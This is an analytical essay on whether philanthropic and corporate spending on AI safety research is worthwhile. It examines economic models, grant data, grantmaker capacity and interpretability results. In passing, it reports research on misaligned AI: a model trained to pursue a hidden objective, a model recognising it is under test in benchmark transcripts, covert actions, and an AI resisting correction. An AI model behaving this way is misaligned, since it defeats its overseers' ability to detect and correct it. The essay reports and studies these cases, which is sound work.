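Jones then ran the model ten million times with random inputs, including a starting risk between 0 and 2 percent and a ξ between 0 and 0.99. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in an article for Stanford's business school. That is about 1,400 times the $0.22 billion that philanthropists gave to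 AI safety in 2025.

The random draws don't test the assumption that spending works. Because every value of ξ between 0 and 0.99 is equally likely, only about one run in a hundred has a ξ below 0.01. Someone who thinks safety research has a fair chance of achieving almost nothing would draw from a very different distribution and get many more zeros.

The reported shares are also hard to reconcile with the model's own inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. The first dollar reduces risk the most, and even it buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety. Yet spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, and the resulting fall in risk, from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, is worth about $33,000.

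The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model counts the reduction in risk from ten years of spending, but it values a life at 180 times one year's consumption when it should use 18 times ten years' consumption. Dividing the value by ten to match reduces the best spending in the baseline to zero. The starting risk would have to be 10 percent for the best spending to return to 15.8 percent. The simulations appear to use the same equation, so the 8.1 percent average is probably too high too.

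A 10 percent risk is not an unusual assumption in this literature. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Lashkari lists reasons to distrust such surveys, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. The case for spending several percent of GDP may therefore survive the correction, but only with a much higher risk than the 1 percent that made the original result striking. It also still depends on the assumed ξ.

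### What doubling would buy

The question of what doubling would achieve is easier to see with a simpler curve. Suppose that risk is proportional to spending raised to the power of minus e:

R(x) = A × x^(−e)

The elasticity is then e at every level of spending, and doubling spending multiplies the risk by 2^(−e). The risk falls by 6.7 percent if e is 0.1, by 0.7 percent if e is 0.01, and not at all if e is 0. These are percentages of the risk itself, so with e = 0.1 a 1 percent risk becomes 0.933 percent.

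Applying the model to the actual field gives a surprisingly strong case for more spending. Doubling the field's $0.22 billion a year for ten years would cost an extra $2.2 billion. The results below assume a starting risk of 1 percent and count only American lives.

| e | Fall in the risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | about 228,000 | about $10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | about 23,000 | about $94,000 |
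| 0.0001 | 0.007% | about 240 | about $9.3 million |
| 0 | none | none | no finite figure |

If a life is valued at $10 million, doubling the budget is worth it for any e above roughly 0.0001. The best economic argument for a larger budget is probably that the field spends so little compared with what is at stake that the extra money would be wasted only if research were almost useless.

But the argument depends on the shape of the curve as well as on e. With this formula, going from $0.22 billion to $0.44 billion cuts the risk by the same percentage as going from $220 billion to $440 billion, so the enormous effect of the first few hundred million dollars is an assumption. On Jones's curve, spending has to be a noticeable fraction of GDP before it reduces the risk much. The same $2.2 billion would save about 90 lives in his baseline, at about $24 million each, which fails the test. Both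 curves slope downwards and flatten out, and no data on AI safety favour one over the other.

Estimating e would require observations of the risk at different levels of spending. Nobody has these, although economists have measured the returns to research in fields such as farming and medicine. Jones assumes the elasticity instead of estimating it. Of two more recent models, one omits the curve and the other fits it to a forecast.

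### Paying to remove the whole risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask in *The Economics of p(doom)* how much consumption an imaginary planner acting for all of humanity would give up to avoid an AI catastrophe. The planner compares two futures. In one, AI takes over the economy, output grows very fast, and humanity might go extinct. In the other, growth is just as fast and extinction is impossible, but consumption is lower by the same fraction every year. The planner's willingness to pay is the fraction that makes the two futures equally good.

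With the mildest assumptions the authors use for this comparison (logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare), a reader can check the result by hand. For an immediate extinction risk p, the fraction is

1 − exp[−p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ)]

where C₀ is consumption today relative to the bare minimum for survival, g is the growth rate after the takeover and ρ is the discount rate. The published results imply that ln C₀ is about 10.8. With a 1 percent risk, growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, the bracket is 10.8 + 10, and the planner would give up about 19 percent of consumption every year.

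Growiec and Prettner's own low-risk case adds a further 1 percent chance of extinction fifty years later, in case an AI whose goals were good at first resists correction when they go wrong. With the same growth and discount rates, the planner would then pay about 25 percent. The figure was at least 10 percent at all the growth and discount rates they tried. They put actual spending at close to zero percent of world output and call the underinvestment in safety and alignment research "colossal".

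That conclusion depends on how much spending reduces the risk, which the model doesn't estimate. The model assumes that the payment removes both risks completely, because it defines the second future as free of them. If the payment only reduced the immediate risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the planner would pay only about 2 percent of consumption for it, and if it had no effect, the planner would pay nothing.

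The research would also have to be finished before the first payment in the calculation. The payments start when AI takes over and continue forever, out of an economy growing at up to 40 percent a year. But Growiec and Prettner say that researchers must solve the alignment problem before the takeover, since a misaligned AI would not let anyone correct it afterwards. Someone would therefore have to pay for the research out of today's much smaller economy, perhaps by borrowing, and the model does not include that.

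Growiec and Prettner's planner can also decline to build the AI. With a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, growth of 30 percent and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would allow transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. A reader who accepts the model's values might therefore conclude that society should first delay the technology, and only secondarily fund more research. Lashkari raises a similar problem with Jones's model. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety spending and slowing down as separate choices.

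### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a frontier developer divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers. In the reference case the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. A regulator can move computing power into safety research, as long as customers don't lose too much and no advance arrives more than a year late.

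Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, K. (Gan calls it S, which here already means something else.) The danger at any moment is multiplied by e^(−K), so knowledge gained early reduces every later danger as well. K grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½ × √(share of compute spent on safety / 5%)]

Half of the learning happens regardless of the safety share, for example through the developer's experience with its own products. The other half grows with the safety share, but with diminishing returns. As a result, doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

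The crucial number is σ, the productivity of safety research, which Gan sets at about 0.086 a month. He derived it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than from experiments. In that example, the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a stricter safety regime. Gan treats the stricter regime as a twelve-month pause at the start and chooses σ so that the pause reduces the risk by the same amount. He acknowledges that this is a modelling choice and that it makes safety research productive.

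The effect of extra safety effort depends heavily on σ. After 18 months with 5 percent of compute on safety, K is about 1.55 and the danger is 21 percent of what it would be with no knowledge. With 10 percent on safety, K is about 1.87 and the danger is 15 percent. Doubling the safety effort cuts the final danger by more than a quarter. If σ were a tenth as large, the same doubling would cut it by about 3 percent.

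Gan takes σ as given and asks who should give up the computing power. If it comes from customers, they get worse service during the 18 months, but every advance arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability. But the world also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for the finished system and for the computing power that capability research will free up.

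Whether to take compute from customers or from capability research depends mainly on what happens to that released computing power. If all of it can go to customers, delay loses a lot of service, and taking compute from customers reduces more hazard per unit of lost service (0.084 units, against 0.062 for capability research). If none of it can, delay loses little service, and capability research becomes the better source, at 0.111. In the baseline, the better source changes when customers end up with 63.5 percent of all computing power. It also changes if the developer already devotes more than about 64 percent to research. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research should be the better source even if customers could use all the computing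 power it released.

Gan also finds that safety research should come earlier than customer use. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger, and a given share of computing power is worth more to customers later, when total computing power is greater and the models are better. This order could be wrong if researchers need advanced models to learn anything useful about them. Gan allows for this possibility, but the result would reverse only if the productivity of safety research rose more than threefold over the 18 months. It is unknown whether productivity would rise that fast, and even that increase might not be enough.

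In the main scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of services. With the extra safety work concentrated early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Gan presents these numbers as consequences of his initial risk judgements, not as estimates.

For a donor, the model mostly shows how much companies spend. A constant version of the customer-funded policy raises the safety share of computing power from 5 to about 15 percent. At the $50 million a day that Anthropic spent on computing in early 2026, the increase would cost roughly $1.8 billion a year, or about eight times the safety philanthropy of 2025. Because learning depends on the share of computing power, a donor who paid for a fixed amount would have less effect as the total doubled every six months.

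### Why companies may spend too little

None of these models explains why companies would not fund the right amount of safety research on their own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives two standard reasons: knowledge spillovers and large upfront fixed costs. Trout works for an AI risk insurer and wants insurers to help correct the problem, but economists have long given the same two reasons for research in general.

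In an invented example, a new method for catching dangerous behaviour in AI agents costs $100 million to develop and almost nothing to copy. Five developers would each save $40 million in accidents and lawsuits by using it. Together they would save $200 million, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $60 million while its four rivals gained $40 million each, so each does better by waiting for another to pay. The fixed cost makes this worse, because doing only half of the research may produce no method, and a single firm cannot start with a cheap version and expand it later.

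The developers' calculation also leaves out harm to people who are neither owners nor customers. If the method would prevent another $500 million of harm to the public, but courts would never make the companies pay for that harm, the companies don't count the benefit. Competition also discourages spending on safety. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each believes the race will go on without it and that it may be safer than its rivals. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

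The spillover argument is strong for research that every company could use but none could sell, and weaker for research that improves a product. A developer can charge more for a chatbot that invents fewer facts, so it has good reason to fund that research itself. A donor who pays for the same work may only be saving the company money. The argument therefore suggests that donors should look for results that are easy to copy and give the discoverer no commercial advantage.

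Spillovers imply that companies will leave some worthwhile safety research undone, provided that worthwhile projects exist. This argument gives no estimate of how many such projects there are or how much danger each would remove. Capability research also spills over, since rivals copy one another's training methods, so the argument alone cannot establish that the balance between safety and capability research is wrong.

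### Researchers' and funders' own estimates

People in the field have tried to estimate the effect of money or labour directly. A common unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. If we count only Americans alive today, one microdoom saves 340 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 billion at $10 million per life.

In a 2023 forum post called *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety*, Nikola Jurkovic estimated how many microdooms one additional career would avert. One version of his model has 350 people in the field and an ideal size of 100,000. It assumes that a field of the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The next person then contributes

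0.20 / (350 × ln 100,000) ≈ 0.00005

or about 50 microdooms. A simpler version assumes that growing from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points in a straight line, which gives about 10 microdooms each. Jurkovic called the models extremely naive. The number of people in the field was something he could roughly count. The 20 and 10 percentage points were guesses, and the answer is proportional to them. In the logarithmic version it also shrinks as the field grows, so with 1,000 people the next career would avert only about 17.

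In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models for programmes that bring students and professionals into the field. The models estimate research years per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the researcher and the relevance of the topic. Their inputs include a programme's cost, the number of participants, and the change in each participant's chance of doing safety research. Organisers can count costs and participants, but the change in people's careers is harder to know, and the relevance of a topic is the modellers' judgement. The models don't convert research years into lower risk, so they are more useful for comparing two training programmes than for deciding whether to fund either.

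Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, compared possible grants with its "last dollar", meaning the least valuable grant it expected to make before its money ran out. Any grant that would do more good per dollar than that was worth making now. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, described this work on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021 and gave a working figure of $200 trillion per "world saved", or $200 million per microdoom. The figure came from biosecurity spending and was meant to be conservative, and she expected AI work to do better. It again relied on a judgement about what fraction of the risk the spending would remove.

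The assumptions differ widely when converted to the same unit. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that a research career costs $5 million.

| Assumption | Implied cost of one microdoom |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline curve, first dollar | about $8 billion |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar, from biosecurity | $200 million |
| 1% risk, e = 0.01, doubling from $0.22 billion a year | about $32 million |
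| Jurkovic, straight line | about $500,000 |
| Jurkovic, logarithmic | about $100,000 |

The highest figure is about 80,000 times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from different starting risks, since Jones assumes a total risk of 1 percent and Jurkovic assumes a reducible risk of more than 20 percent. Most of the gap comes from different guesses about what money or people achieve.

A supporter of more funding could reply that four of the five figures are far below $3.4 billion. Even if Jurkovic's straight-line estimate were a thousand times too optimistic, a microdoom would cost $500 million, still well below that threshold. This serious argument explains why people who disagree about almost every input can agree that the field should grow.

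But a wide margin protects a donor only if the effect is smaller than expected, not if it is zero or if the research does harm by helping a developer build a dangerous system sooner. Suppose a grant has a 10 percent chance of averting 50 microdooms and a 90 percent chance of doing nothing. It averts 5 on average and easily passes the test. If it also has a 10 percent chance of adding 50 microdooms by speeding up AI, the average is zero, and the grant fails the test however highly the donor values human life. To rule that out, the donor needs evidence about what grants have led to. The models show how much a reduction in risk would be worth, but they contain no evidence that money can buy one.

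## What past funding produced

There is a fair amount of evidence about whether a decade of grants produced research, but very little about whether the people who build or govern AI systems used the results.

### Grants and papers

The most detailed public history of AI safety funding is a July 2026 dataset that traces the field's genealogy from 2005 onwards. It lists 129 actors and 323 documented events, such as the founding of an institute or the award of a grant. The itemised grants total about $764 million, of which $326 million went to field-building, more than to any research topic. Field-building covers training programmes, fellowships, funds that pass money on to others, and some large government programmes.

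Researchers also published far more safety papers over these years. A keyword search that counts each paper once found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. The number of papers didn't closely follow grant spending. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety fell from a peak of about $82 million in 2021 to between $28 million and $50 million in 2024, depending on the method of counting, while the yearly number of papers grew more than sixfold. Some of those papers may have come from the 2021 grants, since a student who wins a fellowship can take years to publish. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew in many researchers whom no safety donor paid, and some authors probably began to use the word "safety" for work they were already doing.

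One person compiled the dataset, so its event counts depend partly on how thoroughly that person searched each period. The search was most thorough for the years since 2024, which is partly why they look the busiest. About a third of the $764 million in funding consists of programme budgets that the British, Canadian and Australian governments announced, some of them spread over four or five years, and the agencies may not have spent it all. The dataset also includes only $177 million of grants from Open Philanthropy, although the funder's yearly totals come to about $305 million.

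The largest gap is in recent grants. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient Giving alone gave the field over $400 million in 2025, which is more than the dataset records for all funders between the start of 2024 and mid-2026. Coefficient supplied that figure privately. It is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and used to employ the article's author. Manifund's *Trace*, another database of grants from public sources, could help check the older totals, but it can't include a figure that the funder hasn't published.

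Coefficient's $400 million is nearly twice PierreChuzeville's figure of $220 million for all philanthropic spending on strictly defined AI safety in 2025. Coefficient probably counts policy work and training that his definition leaves out. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates Western AI safety philanthropy at between $250 million and $600 million a year. If the true baseline is near the top of that range, doubling the field would cost well over twice as much as it would from a baseline of $220 million.

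Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, seems at first to have achieved a great deal on very little money. The dataset records only $1.04 million in grants for it. The compiler compared research topics by dividing

papers on the topic / (papers per dollar across the field × dollars granted to the topic)

so that a topic with an average number of papers for its money scores 1. Interpretability scored about 37.

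Most of the money behind interpretability is missing from that calculation. Chris Olah and his colleagues did much of the founding work while employed by OpenAI and later Anthropic. Investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, but the dataset keeps investments separate from grants. The score would have fallen to 1 if recorded spending had been about $38 million, so with Goodfire's money alone included, interpretability would no longer have looked like a bargain. Interpretability papers also grew more slowly than safety papers as a whole, increasing about 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, compared with about 11-fold.

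### How much money the field can absorb

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can turn into good work in a given time. Funders with plenty of money can still run short of good projects, or of people to find and check them. Let P be the number of projects worth funding in a year, G the number of grantmakers, and k the number of good projects that one grantmaker can find and investigate. If money is no obstacle, the number of good grants is roughly

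min(P, G × k)

Suppose there are 600 good projects and 40 grantmakers who can each handle ten. They will make 400 good grants. A larger budget won't change that, but ten more grantmakers would add another 100. Beyond 60 grantmakers, new ones would find only projects that weren't worth funding.

Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, described both limits shortly before the funder issued a call for technical safety proposals in February 2025. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back Open Philanthropy's giving for a year or two. But he said that when his team tried to find out what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by "how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants there were. The call, *Request for Proposals*, offered about $40 million over five months, and more if enough good applications arrived.

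A call like that can raise P, because researchers design projects when they know somebody will pay for them. The supply of projects seems to have grown. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the commentator thezvi (2025) describes three rounds of recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many from groups that had grown to need more money than the fund could give. In the last two rounds, he worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications.

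In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that the field has only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers worldwide, though the estimate took him twenty minutes and he has low confidence in it. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million each. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient for another funder, the Astralis Foundation, writes that at Coefficient he regularly saw plausible proposals turned down or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had warned on one of its application pages that it might have to stop taking submissions if it lacked the staff to assess them. Hazell reports that Coefficient paused its call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for other work.

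80,000 Hours reports the same shortage. It quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, who expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. He says that without the hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. PierreChuzeville's scenario of $6.84 billion in 2028 would require about 230 grantmakers at $30 million each. Funders could manage with fewer by making much larger grants to groups they already know, but they would do less checking per dollar.

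Favaloro, Hazell and Muehlhauser have all worked for the same funder, and Hazell and 80,000 Hours were both trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers. Their testimony still deserves weight, because a funder gains little by admitting that it leaves good projects unfunded. It is weaker evidence of how good those projects are, since nobody knows whether an unevaluated proposal was worth funding. Some of the shortage of evaluators may be easy to relieve. Braun says in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that leading interpretability researchers are asked to assess far fewer funding proposals than they could handle, though he adds that he doesn't follow grantmaking closely.

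Some parts of the field can absorb more money than others. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington can use the money coming from AI companies' employees. Giving these groups more than they can handle could provoke a political backlash, in which case more money would do harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* suggested in September 2026 that billionaires already fund most of the obvious things, and that the remaining opportunities for small donors include candidates and partisan groups that can't accept some kinds of institutional money.

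A field that grows quickly may also have to shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the fortunes of the older donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, also depend heavily on AI, so they might not be able to rescue groups that had relied on the new money to hire. Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI stalled. Chen has an interest in these questions because he runs an incubator for AI safety software projects, as he explains in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

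### How funders choose

More grantmakers will help only if they can tell strong proposals from weak ones. In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained that the five main institutional funders choose by intuition. He had a grievance, since all five had turned his group down and it had run out of money, and he also wanted funders to shift money from research to advocacy. But he made two specific claims, that none of the five scores applications with a written rubric and that almost none of their staff had made grants outside effective altruism, the charitable movement from which much of the field grew.

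He had helped to run grant competitions for homelessness services. Judges there awarded points on published criteria, such as up to eight for supplying as many apartments as promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance, and applicants could see the scores afterwards. When Open Philanthropy rejected his own group, it said that the group's "counterfactual impact" fell below an "especially high bar" and expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", but gave no score for either. Open Philanthropy does publish criteria, including an applicant's track record and theory of change, and says that it weighs them as a whole. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a lead reviewer rates each application from −5 to +5, but the fund doesn't tell applicants what would earn a particular rating. Other managers may add ratings, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which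 at one point was 2.9.

In reply, one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund has formal criteria, which is wrong, because the homelessness competitions have them. Another said that accurate cost-effectiveness estimates are so difficult that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative guesses. A third grantmaker worried that scoring advocacy groups on their meetings with Congress would lead them to arrange hundreds of useless ones. 80,000 Hours interviewed several grantmakers and also says that they mostly use heuristics, gut feeling, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants.

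Written scores would probably make decisions more consistent and easier to challenge, but they would not make those decisions accurate. The homelessness rubric works because an occupied apartment is very close to what the funder wants. A safety rubric would have to award points for papers, meetings or benchmark scores, so a funder could apply it consistently and still choose badly.

It would be more useful for funders to write down what they expect from each grant and later publish how often they were right. Longview says it includes numerical predictions in its grant recommendations to donors. A few hundred such predictions, with their results, would show whether grantmakers can at least foresee outputs. Outsiders can contribute judgements too. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* described grantmaking.ai, a public site for sharing evaluations of projects.

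### Successes without a comparison group

Some grants have clearly led to a lot of activity. Hazell quotes Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, on one example, a training programme for safety researchers called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). It began as a side project by students connected with a Stanford group, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

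That is good evidence that a small grant helped build a large training programme, but weaker evidence that the field has many more researchers as a result. MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and people who get in might well have found another way into the field. Suppose that 80 of every 100 alumni work in safety, but so do 60 of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place (the 60 is invented). The programme would then have added 20 researchers per 100 places, a quarter of the 80 it could report.

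The successes that funders publish have no such comparison group, and the funders choose which ones to publish. Hazell says that many of the most impressive wins he knows about are too sensitive to describe, and advises anyone who needs more evidence to ask grantmakers privately. Published accounts give less detail about failures. 80,000 Hours mentions grantmakers who regret particular grants, including grants for advocacy that caused a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach, but doesn't name the grants.

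Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks the grant probably would not have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly. Her account is fairly persuasive, and it is better evidence that funding made a difference than a general statement that the field depends on philanthropy, because it identifies what the two researchers would probably have done otherwise. But it comes from the funder and covers only the founding of the organisation.

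The Long-Term Future Fund could use its own files to make a rough estimate of what its grants changed, by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below its funding threshold. If the threshold were 2.9, the fund would have accepted an application that scored 3.0 and rejected one that scored 2.8, though the two were probably about equally good. It could follow both groups for three years, but it would need to record which rejected applicants found another funder.

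### China as a contrast

China has safety researchers but very little independent money to pay them. ChinaTalk attributes this more to law than to a lack of wealth or concern. China has 539 billionaires, by Forbes's count, but the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership and steers it towards approved causes such as education and health. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. An American donor therefore can't fund a Chinese equivalent of Redwood without meeting these requirements. An older account, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, found only one group in the country doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for everything himself.

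Chinese safety research happens mainly in state-backed institutions. Shanghai AI Lab, which also builds its own models, accounts for roughly one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier-safety research kept by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that tracks the field. Safety papers evidently get written without philanthropy, which has more influence on who chooses the research questions. ChinaTalk notes that a young researcher in the United States can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading company considers important. China has very few such jobs. The state doesn't necessarily make up for the missing donors either. In a Sixth Tone article some years ago, Concordia said that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research.

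Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead over China in model safety. Concordia compares 47 frontier models on safety and capability, and most of the gap between the two countries disappears when those two companies are left out. This suggests that American philanthropy has not made American models safer in general, which would probably have put most American developers well ahead of Chinese ones. Other American models may still resist jailbreaks better than Chinese models do. Adam Gleave of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI finds Google's and xAI's models easier to break than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Chinese models easier still.

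The contrast with China is useful for understanding independent research careers, but the countries differ in too many ways to attribute the safety of their models to donations. Chinese developers have different regulators and less access to advanced chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the two companies with the closest ties to safety philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI, and both Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. But donors worried about safety would naturally choose companies whose founders shared the worry, and one of Anthropic's early investors has said that the company could have raised as much without them.

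### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years for general support. The grant accounts for most of the rise in Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours estimates that donations to the whole field came to only about $9 million in 2017, so its figure evidently excludes the grant. Whether 2017 was a record year for safety funding therefore depends on whether a grant to OpenAI counts.

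OpenAI was then a nonprofit with reported pledges of $1 billion from other backers, so Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year was probably not decisive. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not from the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and stayed until 2021. Outsiders can't know which board decisions his presence changed, so they can't judge the grant by its stated purpose.

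The grant may have contributed to both good and bad results. During those years, OpenAI's researchers did early work on interpretability and on training models with human feedback. In 2019, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and its products later helped start the commercial race that many safety donors fear. If his seat gave the safety researchers more influence, the grant may have been money very well spent, but if it mainly made OpenAI more attractive to recruits who cared about safety, it may have sped up the arrival of powerful systems. Nobody can defensibly estimate the net effect, or even be sure whether it was positive.

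### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

A company can give safety researchers a large share of its computing power, an amount few donors can afford. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

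Leike said when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. The promise covered only 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total doubled every year, the promised amount would be 1.25 percent of the total by July 2027.

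The team produced research, including experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and helped run a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. But because most of the computing power apparently never arrived, we can't tell from this episode what the full 20 percent would have produced. The episode is a reason to count money and computing power when researchers receive them, because a tracker that counted the 2023 announcement would have recorded a large increase in safety spending that mostly didn't happen.

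### Has interpretability been worth it?

Many interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer AI models, so that an inspector could read off what a model was planning. A leading method was the sparse autoencoder. A model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rebuild x from a large dictionary of patterns:

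x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x badly and for using many patterns at once, so most of the f's are zero. Ideally, each pattern stands for one idea. In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers strengthened it, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

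The demonstration showed that the pattern influences what the model writes, but not that the method would catch a dangerous model. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical test, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in x fitted to labelled examples, did better than the sparse autoencoders, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Later that year it adopted what it called a pragmatic approach, which means starting from a concrete safety problem and trying the simplest method first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, no longer expects interpretability to solve alignment by itself, but he still considers it an important tool among several.

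Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, goes further and thinks interpretability has been a net loss for the field. The recorded grants are so small that the main loss must be researchers' time. Interpretability was one of the directions that people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about, and it attracted talented people who could have worked on testing or controlling models. Whether Shlegeris is right depends on what those people would otherwise have achieved. He knows both subjects, because Redwood did interpretability research before it turned to AI control, but he also leads an organisation committed to control.

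The defenders' best evidence comes from audits. In March 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't separate the value of interpretability from the value of seeing the training data.

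Anthropic has since used interpretability on a model it was about to release. In May 2026 it published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 percent of real use. The model's written answers might not show this, so the method gave Anthropic useful information about how far to trust its test scores. Whether it made Opus 4.6 safer depends on how Anthropic used that information.

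A more recent result could change the assessment again. In autumn 2026, researchers claimed that individual neurons mostly have a single meaning after all, and that labelling them one by one is feasible. In *AI #191*, thezvi called this excellent news but thought the first reactions had exaggerated it. If the claim holds up, interpretability will be easier than expected. It would also mean that sparse autoencoders, designed for neurons that seemed to mix many meanings, addressed a smaller problem than their inventors believed.

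The success or failure of interpretability research would be weak evidence about the effect of philanthropy, because AI companies did much of the work and paid for it themselves. Anthropic could also use its own method without persuading anyone outside the company.

### How often developers adopt outside research

Most grants go to people outside the AI companies, who must then get the companies to adopt their work. Some have clearly succeeded. ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities before their release, and Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on training that reduced covert actions. Outside work can also influence a company through the public. 80,000 Hours lists METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete among the most influential work that philanthropy has supported. The graph informs people about AI but doesn't directly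 make any model safer.

Methods also enter companies when researchers take jobs there. Berger says that MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. A developer that hires a researcher benefits from work that donors paid for, without having to cite a paper or adopt a named method. This may be the most important route, but publication counts barely capture it. When researchers leave nonprofits for companies, though, fewer people are left to do independent research.

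A list of adopted methods doesn't show what share of safety research developers adopt, and there seems to be no published estimate of that share. If developers had put 40 of the 3,813 safety papers of 2025 into practice, the share would be about 1 percent, but whether that was a good result would depend on which 40 they were. Developers don't publish their full training and monitoring procedures, so outsiders often can't tell whether a method is in use. And if a company's own team was already working on the same idea, the grant may have brought the method forward by only a few months.

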